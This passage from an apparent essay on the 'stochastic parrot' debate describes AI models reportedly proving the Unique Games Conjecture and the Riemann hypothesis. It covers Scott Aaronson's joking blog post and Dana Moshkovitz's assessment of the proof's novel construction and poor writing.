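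These results are stronger evidence against the parrot view than Skill-Mix was. Yu and colleagues had to estimate the chance that a combination was new, whereas nobody had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for a model to copy. When Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Aaronson (2026) jokingly titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. So many readers missed the joke that he had to add a note explaining it.

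The panel's question about AGI is harder to settle this way, because most intellectual work lacks the exact statements and computer-checkable proofs of mathematics. Even within mathematics the models' abilities were uneven, much as Choi had described in 2023. Aaronson quoted messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the proof's central construction completely new, but the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. The citations were often irrelevant. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.
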